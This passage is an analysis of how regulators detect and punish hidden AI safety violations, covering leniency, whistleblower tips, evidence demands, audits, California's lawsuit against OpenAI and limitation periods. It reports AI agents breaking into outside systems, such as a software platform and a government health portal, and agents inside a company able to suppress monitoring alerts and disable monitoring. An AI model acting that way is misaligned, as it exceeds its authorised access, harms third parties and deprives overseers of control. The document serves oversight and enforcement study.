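Authorities can't count hidden cartels, so they can't tell whether the reform reduced their number. In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), Nathan Miller looked for indirect evidence in the cartels that the Antitrust Division prosecuted from 1985 to early 2005. He reasoned that if leniency helped to find cartels, discoveries should jump soon after the reform. If it also discouraged companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level, because there would be fewer to find.

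Suppose authorities find 20% of 100 cartels each year, and leniency raises that rate to 32%. They would find 32 cartels in the first year, but only 16 a year if the number of cartels later fell to 50. A low count can therefore result from either successful deterrence or poor enforcement, and the early rise in detections helps distinguish the two.

Miller found both the jump and the later fall. He used a model of how cartels form and collapse to estimate that the reform raised the detection rate by 62% and cut the rate at which cartels formed by 59%. The percentages depend on the model, and the reform was a single event. The division was also pursuing larger international cartels and winning much larger fines in the 1990s, which could account for part of the change.

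Critics object that leniency mainly catches cartels that are already failing. The game above supports this objection. If the developers' expected gain from continuing falls from 15 to less than 12, A would lose more by staying silent than the 10 it would lose by confessing. Profitable cartels have more reason to stay quiet. Andreas Stephan (2009) examined early leniency cases in the EU and argued that the programme's apparent success owed much to cartels that had already collapsed or that US authorities had already uncovered.

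A confession about a cartel that has already ended still lets authorities punish it and helps victims claim compensation, but it prevents less harm than a confession about an active one. Miller found that cartel discoveries later fell. This is some evidence against the strongest form of the criticism, that leniency catches only dying cartels, because such leniency would do little to discourage new ones.

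### One developer acting alone

A developer that acts alone in hiding a failed test has no accomplice who might confess first. If it stays silent, only its own staff, outsiders who test the model and regulators might expose it.

Immunity alone would therefore achieve little. A company gains from confessing if the penalty it avoids, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds the cost of confessing. With a 20% chance of detection, full immunity from SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is worth $200,000. A developer that announced it had misreported a bioweapons test could lose far more than that in sales.

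Other regulators do reward companies that confess alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it, generally within 60. The company must act before a regulator or an outsider would have found the problem. The agency can still take away any profit from the violation. Otherwise, a company could break the rules, keep the money and confess when it suited it.

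An AI regulator could make a company and its employees race to report violations. The Justice Department tried this in 2024 with a reward programme for certain corporate crimes. If an employee reported both internally and to the department, the company could still qualify for the most lenient treatment by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint, even if the employee had reached the department first. The employee could still receive a reward. A similar rule for AI safety would need larger penalties than SB 53's, a reward, and a deadline short enough that the company couldn't use the time to remove evidence.

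Outside evaluators could serve as the missing second party. If an evaluator helped a developer misrepresent a test, a regulator could offer immunity to whichever reported the other first. Honest evaluators would instead need protection from retaliation, a gap that Gitau and colleagues found in the federal bill.

### Checking a tip

Suppose an employee writes to a regulator: "The bioweapons results in the system card came from the March version. My manager told us to call it final." The tip could lead to a serious case, but the employee may be mistaken or may not know all the facts.

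The investigator should first separate what the employee saw from what the employee heard. "I ran the test on 12 March" is first-hand knowledge, while "Everyone on the team knows" could mean that one person said it and others repeated it. If three employees send the same tip, the investigator should ask each how they learned of it, because if they all heard it from one engineer, they count as a single source.

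The investigator should next compare the source's documents with what the company has published. In this case, the useful documents would be the test log, the identifier of the released model and the manager's message. The investigator should ask for the original file where possible, since a screenshot doesn't preserve the record of when the file was created or changed. A source may hand over documents they already hold lawfully, but shouldn't search systems outside their job. An official who encourages such a search may expose the source to a lawsuit and give the company grounds to challenge the evidence. It's better to learn exactly where a record is and then formally demand it from the company.

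A tip can be true even if the source has a bad motive. An employee who has just lost a promotion may be the first person angry enough to tell the truth, and neither SB 53 nor the EU directive requires good motives. But the motive does suggest what to check. If the source stands to receive a reward, has a pending lawsuit or is about to join a rival, the investigator should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source's word, and ask what the source has left out.

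Some of the documents may contain legal advice. The company's confidential communications with its lawyers are normally privileged, and an employee can't give up that privilege for the company. An investigator who opens an email from the company's lawyer should stop reading, record what happened and pass the file to a lawyer outside the case. If investigators use privileged material, a court may exclude it or remove them from the case. The facts themselves aren't privileged, so investigators can still ask which version the team tested.

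An investigator's questions can reveal who the source is. If five people received a manager's message and the investigator quotes it in a request, the company will know that one of the five has talked. A request for all test logs and version records from February to May would capture the same evidence without pointing to anyone. The investigator should keep the source's name in a separate file, limit who can open it, and avoid contacting the source on a work phone or laptop.

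The file should also record when the tip arrived, who read it and what it revealed. If the company later punishes the source, the arrival date will help show that the report came first. Like the date of a referral, it may also affect a limitation period.

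## Compelled evidence and independent audits

An employee can tell a regulator that a bioweapons test used the March version of a model, but the regulator needs the developer's records to prove it. The regulator can use a legal power to demand these records, or rely on auditors who check the developer regularly. Regulators rarely make demands until they suspect something, and auditors may see only what the developer agrees to show them.

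### The records that settle the question

Five kinds of record can resolve most suspicions of a testing shortcut or a hidden failure.

| Record | Evidence of a violation | Evidence that clears the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | Runs that staff cut short or left out of the system card | Every reported run, with matching dates and settings | Staff can edit or delete logs |
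| Hashes of model versions | The tested and released models have different hashes | The hashes match | A trivial change to a file alters its hash |
| Release approvals | A manager approved the release knowing a test was unfinished | The manager had the complete results | The form may leave out the discussion behind the decision |
| Incident tickets | Someone recognised an incident weeks before the company reported it | The first alert came just before the report | Staff may never have opened a ticket |
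| Internal messages | An instruction to leave out a result | A discussion of an honest mistake | Jokes and shorthand are easy to misread |

Comparing hashes is the quickest check on the bioweapons example. If the test log contains a hash of the model's weights, the investigator can compare it with a hash of the released weights. Two different files almost never share a hash, so if the log is genuine, a match means the team tested the weights it released. The filters and hidden instructions around the model need separate hashes. A mismatch is weaker evidence, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash. The investigator would then need to get the list of changes between the two versions or run the test on both.

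A dishonest developer can rewrite a log, but it will struggle to make every related record agree. Suppose a developer reports in its system card that it ran a test 3,000 times, and each run occupies one machine for 20 minutes, for a total of 1,000 machine-hours. If the developer's computing records show that the testing team used only 150 machine-hours, the team completed at most 450 runs.

### The order of the demands

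The investigator should begin with a preservation notice, a letter telling the company to keep certain records and stop deleting them automatically. The Iowa Attorney General and 14 colleagues included such a demand in their August letter to OpenAI. A US company must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and a notice makes it hard to claim that it didn't foresee one, even though the notice isn't a court order. If the company then destroys electronic records to keep them from the other side, a federal court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company. The notice should mention whatever the company normally deletes first, such as chat messages and saved copies of early model versions.

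The investigator should next make a narrow request for documents, such as records of every run of the named bioweapons test between 1 February and the release, including abandoned runs, with the model's identifier, the settings and the results. A request for "all documents about safety" could lead to months of argument and produce little more than promotional material. To find hidden failures, the investigator should first ask for the company's list of incidents, then choose which tickets to read.

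The company may still leave out relevant files, so the investigator should ask for a random sample of the files it searched but held back. If a sample of 300 contains nothing relevant, the true share of relevant files is probably below 1%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to rare failures. But if the company held back 500,000 files, up to 5,000 of them could still be relevant.

Testimony works best after the investigator has read the documents, because a witness can't easily give a vague answer about a message the investigator can show them. It usually makes sense to question the engineer who ran the test before the executive who approved the release. In a US lawsuit, the other side can make a company appoint a representative, who must find out what the company knows and testify on its behalf. Unlike individuals, companies can't refuse to incriminate themselves.

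Direct access to the model normally comes last, because it requires specialists and the documents will show which version to ask for. It should come sooner if the company is about to delete that version. An inspector with both the tested and released versions can run the same prompts on each, which outsiders can't do because they have no trustworthy reference copy.

### California's subpoenas and lawsuit

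California's Attorney General can subpoena documents and testimony before suing anyone. If a company refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Courts generally enforce it when the investigation falls within the Attorney General's powers and the demand is relevant and reasonably specific. The company can still withhold confidential legal advice.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He then subpoenaed OpenAI as part of what the California Department of Justice called a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models. The Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates it to October. The office probably served it on 30 September and announced it the next day, because Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena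 amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* places the announcement a day after news of a federal inquiry broke on 30 September.

Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks later. His complaint makes two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. It is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

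SB 53 is not a separate claim, but it could support the first one because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another statute. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. However, IBTimes UK's summary of the claim mentions misleading statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but not SB 53.

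The older law is more practical for the state in that it doesn't require a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face attack probably wasn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. Its disadvantage is that each penalty is small. At $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $400,000 if the court counted each as one violation, which is less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. But courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation, as they did in California's case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants. An appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in that case in 2022.

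In its complaint, the state also alleges that OpenAI answered the investigation's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of repeated obstruction.

OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees about the severity and points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

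If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI has handed over hardly any of the internal records that could show who knew what. A letter to a victim proves that OpenAI knew of an incident by the letter's date, but not how much earlier the company found out. Briefings can't replace the records because the company decides what goes into them. However, seven weeks is a short time to search and review a large company's files, and the complaint gives only one side of the negotiations. The subpoenas and any written objections from OpenAI would help a judge decide whether the company was obstructive or merely slow.

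A complete list of incidents would also clarify Bonta's statement that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that these are losses of control that OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been an agent opening a web page it shouldn't have. The list should give the date of each incident, when staff discovered it, which outside systems the agents reached and when OpenAI told their owners.

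The lawsuit gives the state another way to get this information. During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and witnesses. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened and that the judge could also order better monitoring. Myrow cautioned that the public might not see the evidence if the parties settle before trial.

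California's discovery rules also allow a party to inspect and test relevant objects and electronic data, so the state could ask for access to the models and should keep its own copy of any results. In The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. Its lawyers told the court in November 2024 that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the experts' work, apparently by accident. OpenAI blamed a change that the plaintiffs had asked it to make to the machines.

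### The federal inquiry

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires the recipient to provide documents, testimony or written answers before any lawsuit. The recipient normally has up to 20 days to ask the agency to cancel or narrow the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to a federal court to enforce the demand.

On 30 September, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the FTC was investigating the leading American developers and METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack. They expected the FTC to demand information from the companies in the following weeks. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, the FTC confirmed that it was looking at risks to consumers and had opened the inquiry in the summer. Capelouto and Gold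 reported that the inquiry began before the attack, so the attack can't have prompted it.

The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential. Outsiders tend to learn of a demand only when the recipient mentions or challenges it, so a lack of news since September doesn't mean the agency has dropped the matter. Myrow noted that such inquiries can take years.

METR's inclusion is unusual because it evaluates models and doesn't sell them. The FTC's consumer-protection powers mostly don't cover genuine nonprofits, but the agency can demand evidence from anyone who may have it. METR has seen records of what OpenAI's agents did, so it would be a useful witness even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. But METR depends on developers for access, and a developer may show it less next time if what it learns can end up with a regulator.

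If the Justice Department's Antitrust Division suspects a secret agreement between developers, it can issue its own civil investigative demands, and in a criminal case it can use a grand jury to compel documents and testimony. The European Commission can search companies' offices without warning in a cartel case, as it did with the German carmakers.

### The EU's access to models

The AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models let the European Commission demand documents and information from a provider, and evaluate the model itself if the answers are insufficient or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The provisions don't include surprise searches. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, contains the detailed rules.

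Under Article 2, the Commission must specify what access it wants, by what technical means and by when. It can ask for any access that suits the purpose of the evaluation, including:

- the interface that customers' software uses, or internal access up to the level that the provider gives its own employees;
- the source code and the model's weights;
- the computers on which the model runs;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it, for example by altering hidden instructions halfway through a conversation.

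The provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds. Without them, an inspector who needs 3,000 runs to find a rare failure could wait weeks for the results.

The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the inspectors' activity to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the inspectors' prompts might work out what they suspected and adjust the model before they finished. But if the developer later disputes the findings, it will have no record of its own to compare with theirs. The inspectors should therefore save every prompt, answer and setting.

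The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. Under Article 3, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and take into account any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, protect confidential information and remain independent throughout. The provider can object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if serious doubts arise. Under Article 4, the Commission can choose experts through an open call, from a standing list or through public procurement, or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly.

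These rules may exclude some of the most experienced experts, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and many of them have worked with developers. Past contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the Commission would have to weigh them, and a developer unhappy with the results would probably raise them as an objection.

No American agency has such detailed rules for inspecting a model. An inspector with the weights of both the March and the final versions could find out whether the bioweapons results would have differed. But the AI Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that never leaves the developer's research systems. A provider can also ask for more time, and the Commission's power to evaluate helps little if the developer has already deleted the version it tested.

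The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings, so it may be investigating a developer without having announced anything. In an urgent case, it can temporarily keep a model off the market if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious damage. A request for documents or access restarts the limitation period for a fine.

Before officials accept a document that could identify a whistleblower, they should explain the rules on who can see it. After the Commission sends a developer its preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the file. A few named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read every document in the file without redactions, but they can't pass the documents on to the developer. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever supplied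 it.

### Routine audits

An auditor checks a developer on a schedule, so it can find a shortcut that nobody suspected. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that some members of Congress also want developers to submit their most powerful models to independent security audits. The value of an audit depends on what the auditor can see, who pays for it, and whether the auditor must report violations.

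An auditor who receives only the system card and a summary of the results can check that they agree, but won't find a discarded run. Even with access to the logs, the auditor has to decide which tests to check. If a developer ran 60 safety tests and took shortcuts in two, an auditor who checks ten at random has a 31% chance of choosing at least one of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check 47. It makes more sense to start with the tests in which the model scored just under a danger threshold, where the developer had most to gain from a shortcut, and add a few at random so that the developer can't predict which tests will be checked.

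Annual audits are also slow. If violations are spread evenly over the year, the average one happens six months before the year ends. If the auditor needs another three months to report, that violation is revealed nine months after it happened. By then, the developer may have replaced the model.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer for months at a time. They could notice problems sooner because they might see a test in progress and hear why the team stopped it early. But they depend on the cooperation of the people they are checking. If the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can limit which systems the evaluators use or ask them to leave.

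Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the normal system, auditors often reported that pollution was just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid these auditors more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

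The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' funding mattered. It still suggests a sensible design for AI audits, in which developers pay into a fund, the state assigns the auditors and a second team repeats some of the checks. The state could choose auditors from a registry such as California's, but registration alone wouldn't change who hires auditors or which records they can see.

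An auditor who finds a violation may also be bound by contract to tell only the developer. Under US securities law, if a financial auditor finds a serious illegal act and warns the board that the company has not dealt with it properly, the company has one business day to tell the SEC. If the company doesn't, the auditor must report it to the SEC. An AI law could use the same rule. Developers would have a chance to correct honest mistakes, and they might be more open with an auditor who didn't have to report every small error to the state.

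The EU's independent experts do best on all three points. They can get up to employee-level access, work for the Commission, and report their findings directly to it. But the Commission appoints them for particular evaluations, so they aren't a regular check on every developer. When the first Illinois audits appear, readers can judge them by whether the auditor opened the raw logs, who chose the auditor, and whether the state received the full findings.

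The White House accord scores worst. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it on 29 September, along with OpenAI's Greg Brockman. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* described it as a voluntary set of safety standards based on "robust internal controls". The accord provides for an outside auditor but has no legal force, so a company can decide what the auditor sees and keep the findings private. A company that falsely told customers it had followed the accord could still face a consumer-law claim.

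### Whether demands discourage disclosure

The complaint against OpenAI includes the company's own count of its losses of control. According to the Associated Press, Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less or to avoid looking for problems.

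A developer acting alone often has little to gain by confessing. If disclosing an incident would cost it $5 million and being caught concealing one would cost $20 million, a 20% chance of discovery means that silence costs $4 million on average, which is cheaper than disclosure. A regulator can change that by reducing the cost of disclosure to $3 million, for example, or by raising the cost of being caught above $25 million. Better outside testing would also help, because disclosure becomes cheaper once the chance of discovery passes 25%.

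But disclosing an incident shouldn't exempt a company from investigation. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. If disclosure ended an inquiry, a developer could publish a short, favourable account as soon as it feared exposure and never have to produce the logs. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping that promise without seeing some of the incidents it decided not to publish.

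It is better for a regulator to demand records after a disclosure but reduce the penalty for the incident. American aviation works roughly this way. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and if they report within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't fine them or suspend their licences for an accidental violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and the FAA can still investigate using other evidence. An AI regulator could reduce penalties for a prompt and complete report and keep the full penalty for a false or late one.

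California should also question the developers that have disclosed nothing. OpenAI's complaint that the state has singled it out would be weaker if the state had asked every frontier developer for the same list of incidents, including when each one happened and when staff discovered it. Developers that had already published their incidents would have little to add, while those that had kept them secret would have to reveal them, refuse to answer or lie to the state.

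## Time limits for regulators acting on hidden safety violations

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator about the mislabelled bioweapons results five years and one month after the developer published them. The regulator has a witness and a test log, but whether it can obtain a penalty depends mostly on whether the limitation period started when the developer published the results or when the regulator found out. Under EU law and US federal law, the period generally starts at the time of the conduct. In California, it starts at discovery for some claims, but perhaps not for penalties under SB 53.

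| Regulator and claim | Period | Starts with | Still in time after five years and one month? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act fine | 5 years, or up to 10 if the Commission takes investigative steps | The conduct, or its end if it continues | Only if the conduct continued or the Commission had already acted on it |
| US federal agency, civil penalty under the general rule | 5 years | The violation | No, unless a court pauses the period because of concealment |
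| California Attorney General, SB 53 penalty | Probably 1 year | The violation, or possibly its discovery | Only if courts apply a discovery rule |
| California Attorney General, unfair competition | 4 years | Discovery, or earlier grounds for suspicion | Yes, if nothing gave the state reason to suspect sooner |
| New York Attorney General, RAISE Act penalty | Probably 3 years | The violation | No |
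| New York Attorney General, repeated fraud or illegality | 6 years | The violation | Yes, with 11 months left |

"Probably" marks an inference from a state's general rules that no court has confirmed for its AI safety law.

### The EU's five years

Article 10 of the European Commission's implementing regulation gives the Commission five years from the day of the conduct to fine a provider of a general-purpose AI model, regardless of when the Commission learned of the conduct or how well the provider hid it. The Commission must adopt the fine before the deadline, whereas an American agency only has to file its lawsuit in time. The Commission therefore has to complete its investigation, issue preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to reply, all within the five years.

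The Commission can extend the period by investigating. A request for documents, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings each starts the five years again. The long stop is ten years. Both periods pause while the EU's Court of Justice considers a challenge to the Commission's decision. Here is how the rules work together:

1. A provider skips a compulsory test on 1 September 2026. If the Commission does nothing, its power to fine the provider ends in September 2031.

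2. On 1 March 2031 the Commission asks for the test records. The five years start again and now end in March 2036.

3. On 1 February 2036 it asks for more. Another five years would last until 2041, but the long stop falls in September 2036, so this request gains only about six months.

4. On 1 June 2036 it fines the provider, which immediately goes to court. Two years later the court annuls the fine because of a procedural error. Those two years don't count, so the long stop moves to September 2038 and the Commission has about three months to correct its mistake.

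The exact dates can be a day or more later, because Article 12 starts each period on the next working day.

A request can't revive a period that has ended. If the engineer comes forward in October 2031, the Commission is too late unless it took a step concerning this test before the period ended. A provider could argue that an earlier question about cyberattacks didn't restart the period for a bioweapons test, because Article 10 refers to investigating particular conduct. No published ruling settles the point. The Commission would be safer if its early requests listed every evaluation it might later challenge.

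The rules are also unclear about violations from before August 2026. Providers' duties began a year earlier, but the Commission couldn't impose fines until that month, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) gives 10 August as the date the regulation took effect. A provider that skipped a test in November 2025 would probably argue that the Commission can't fine it for conduct that carried no fine at the time.

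### Whether an untested model is a continuing violation

For "continuing or repeated conduct", the five years start only when the conduct ends. If the provider in the example leaves its untested model on the market until 30 June 2029, and that counts as continuing conduct, the basic period ends in June 2034 and the long stop falls in June 2039. Both dates are almost three years later than if the violation had ended on the day of the skipped test.

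The Commission could argue that the AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, and doesn't limit this duty to launch day. Since the provider could comply at any time by running the evaluation, it would remain in breach until it did. The provider would reply that its omission ended at launch and that later sales are only a consequence of that omission.

That reply is more convincing for a promise tied to a date, such as running a particular test before release, because nobody can keep it afterwards. A general failure to evaluate a model is therefore probably a continuing violation, while one skipped pre-launch test probably isn't. This is an inference from the wording of Article 10, which no court has yet interpreted. The Commission could often describe the same facts either way, so it would do better to allege the missing evaluation as well as the missed date.

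Developers often replace models within a year or two, which limits how much extra time the Commission can gain from this argument. An investigator should find out when the provider withdrew the model everywhere, including from business customers, who may keep access for longer than the public does. If a provider skips the same test for three models in a row, the Commission could also call this repeated conduct and count the time limit from the last release, though the provider would argue that each model was a separate matter.

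### A misleading answer starts a new period

Giving the Commission misleading information is a separate violation, so a misleading answer has its own five years.

Suppose the provider responds to the Commission's questions in April 2032 with an altered test log. The Commission believes it and closes the case that June, then learns in November 2036 that the log was altered. Article 6 allows the Commission to reopen a case that it closed on the basis of misleading information, but it does not extend the ten-year long stop, which ended for the skipped test in September 2036. The Commission could still fine the provider for the altered log until April 2037, or later if it sent a new request about the log before then.

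It therefore helps to ask for specific facts in writing. If a provider gives a false answer to "Which version did the team test, and on what date?", the Commission can later disprove it. A provider asked to describe its approach to safety can reply without committing itself to anything. A provider's written reply to preliminary findings must also be correct, complete and not misleading, which gives investigators another dated statement to check.

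### Why US federal agencies have no discovery rule

Most federal civil penalties fall under a general statute, 28 U.S.C. § 2462, which gives an agency five years "from the date when the claim first accrued". In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), a unanimous Supreme Court held that this period starts when a fraud occurs, not when the agency discovers it.

The SEC accused two executives of letting one investor exploit out-of-date prices in a mutual fund from 1999 to August 2002, in return for an investment in a hedge fund. According to the SEC, the executives banned other investors from doing the same and said they wouldn't tolerate it. The favoured investor earned up to 185%, while long-term investors lost at least 24%. The SEC sued in April 2008, about eight months after the time limit had expired.

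The Court gave several reasons for denying the agency a discovery rule:

- In ordinary usage, a claim accrues when it comes into existence.
- Fraud victims usually have no reason to go looking for fraud, whereas the SEC exists to find it. The SEC can subpoena witnesses, inspect investment advisers' books at any time, pay whistleblowers and offer lenient treatment to those who cooperate.
- Penalties punish wrongdoers and don't compensate victims, so the Court was reluctant to let the threat of them last indefinitely.
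- Judges would struggle to decide when an agency with hundreds of employees "knew" something, or whether it should have found out sooner with the staff and money it had.

The point about investigative powers is much weaker for AI. The SEC can inspect an adviser's books at any time, but no federal agency can do the same with a frontier developer's test logs, and no federal programme pays people specifically for reporting AI safety violations. But an agency with weaker powers would still have to overcome the Court's reading of "first accrued". Congress would do better to write a discovery rule into any federal AI law. The Court mentioned a statute that does this for some penalties. It gives the government six years from when it knew or should have known the facts, but no more than ten years from the violation.

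In *Gabelli*, the Court didn't decide whether a defendant's further efforts to hide a violation could pause the five-year limit, because the SEC had abandoned any argument based on fraudulent concealment. A developer that only publishes a misleading system card may have done nothing beyond the violation itself, but if it later forges a log to satisfy an inspector, the agency has a better argument for more time.

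The decision also concerned only penalties. The trial court had allowed the SEC to seek an injunction and the return of profits, and those claims weren't before the Supreme Court. Congress has since given the SEC ten years to recover profits from deliberate securities fraud. The FTC generally has only three years from a deceptive act to start a case for consumer refunds.

### What investors have to discover

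Private investors do have a discovery rule. An investor alleging securities fraud must sue within two years of discovering the facts or five years of the violation, whichever comes first. In *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Reynolds et al* (2010), a case about hidden safety data, the U.S. Supreme Court explained what counts as discovery.

In 2000 the drug company Merck announced the results of a study of its painkiller Vioxx. About four in every 1,000 patients who took Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with one in 1,000 who took another painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might protect the heart, which would mean that Vioxx wasn't causing harm. In September 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration published a letter calling Merck's marketing misleading, although it accepted that Merck's explanation was possible.

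Investors sued on 6 November 2003. Merck argued that they should have discovered the alleged fraud more than two years earlier. The Court disagreed, because the two years start only when a reasonably diligent investor would have found facts suggesting both that Merck's statements were wrong and that it intended to deceive investors. This applies whether or not the actual investors looked. A warning that would make a sensible investor start asking questions isn't enough to start the two years.

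An AI developer could give a similarly innocent explanation. Suppose outside testers find that a model fails a safety test far more often than its system card states, and the developer blames different test settings. Investors would have good reason to investigate, but the test results alone would be weak evidence of intent. A manager's message telling staff to leave out the failed runs would be much stronger evidence. Under *Merck*, the two years would probably start only when a diligent investor could have found evidence of that kind.

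The five-year limit still applies, so investors who find the message four and a half years after the false statement have six months left to sue, not two years. Investors therefore never get more than the five years that § 2462 gives the SEC to seek penalties, and they may get less.

### SB 53's probable one-year limit

California may give its Attorney General much less time to seek penalties under SB 53, which has no limitation period of its own. *Code of Civil Procedure section 340*, reproduced by Public.law, sets a one-year limit for lawsuits over penalties that a statute makes payable to the state, which seems to include SB 53's. Section 338, reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows three years for claims created by statute but expressly excludes penalties.

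The closest official support concerns a different law, California's consumer privacy act, which also didn't say how long the Attorney General had to sue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to fix this, *AB 1546* (2023), concluded that the one-year limit applied by default. Legislative staff called that limit "unreasonably short" because the state's lawyers might need to trace data through a company's servers, go to court to enforce subpoenas and interview witnesses. The bill, sponsored by the Attorney General's office, proposed five years. Seventeen business associations opposed it and argued that the shorter limit was deliberate.

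Applying the same reasoning to SB 53 is an inference, but a regulator would be unwise to ignore it. For a false system card, the one-year period for suing would probably start on the day of publication. For an unreported incident, it would start once the reporting deadline had passed. If an engineer recognised a reportable incident on 1 June 2026, the report would be due by 16 June and the state would have until about mid-June 2027 to sue. A developer that kept quiet for a year after the deadline could then escape the penalty.

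A discovery rule would prevent that, but section 340 doesn't include one explicitly. In *Aryeh v. Canon* (2013), the California Supreme Court presumed that a limitation statute that doesn't address when a claim accrues includes the usual exceptions, including the discovery rule. The state could rely on that presumption.

A developer could argue that lawmakers chose not to give SB 53 a discovery rule or a longer time limit, since they have done both in other laws. Section 338 contains several discovery rules for public agencies, including for water and air pollution. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Code of Civil Procedure* shows that section 338.1 gives agencies five years from discovery to seek certain environmental penalties. The California Legislature's *CA AB287* set a three-year limit for a cannabis penalty that would otherwise have fallen under the one-year rule.

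The state has the slightly better argument, because courts developed the discovery rule for situations like this, where a company can hide a violation for a year. An older case also shows that the time limit doesn't always run from the date of the conduct. In that case, the Supreme Court of California revived a penalty suit that the state had filed about 21 months after a health facility's earliest alleged violation. But that suit followed a formal process of citations and objections, which SB 53 doesn't have.

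The deadline to sue may pass first for the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, described earlier. OpenAI released the model in early February 2026, so on the strictest reading the Attorney General has until early February 2027 to sue over any SB 53 violation that occurred at launch. A discovery rule would add only a few days, because the Midas Project made its allegation public almost immediately. The state could argue that a violation continued for as long as OpenAI used the model internally without the disputed safeguards. OpenAI denies that its framework required those safeguards. The state's pending lawsuit does not cover this allegation.

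The Legislature could remove doubt about the time limit by adding one sentence to SB 53. Allowing the state to bring a case within five years of discovering a violation, but no more than ten years after the violation occurred, would give it time to investigate and still let developers know when their liability ends.

### California's longer routes

California's Unfair Competition Law gives the state four years to sue. Public prosecutors can use the discovery rule, as the California Court of Appeal established in *People v. Experian Data Corp* (2024), a case about a company that allegedly failed to tell consumers promptly that their data had been stolen.

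The parties agreed that any violation of the notification law by the data company Experian first occurred on 6 September 2013. San Diego's City Attorney sued four and a half years later, on 6 March 2018, which was too late unless an exception such as the discovery rule applied. One trial judge let the case continue, reasoning that *Gabelli* didn't control because California courts apply the discovery rule more readily than federal courts do, and because the city also wanted an injunction. Another judge then refused to apply the rule to a government claim for penalties, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision. Severson's *Unfair Competition, Limitations, Delayed Discovery Rule Applies, 1, 11*, a law firm's summary, explains that many California statutes already give public prosecutors a discovery rule, and that Experian's alleged failure was hard to detect even after the theft became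 public.

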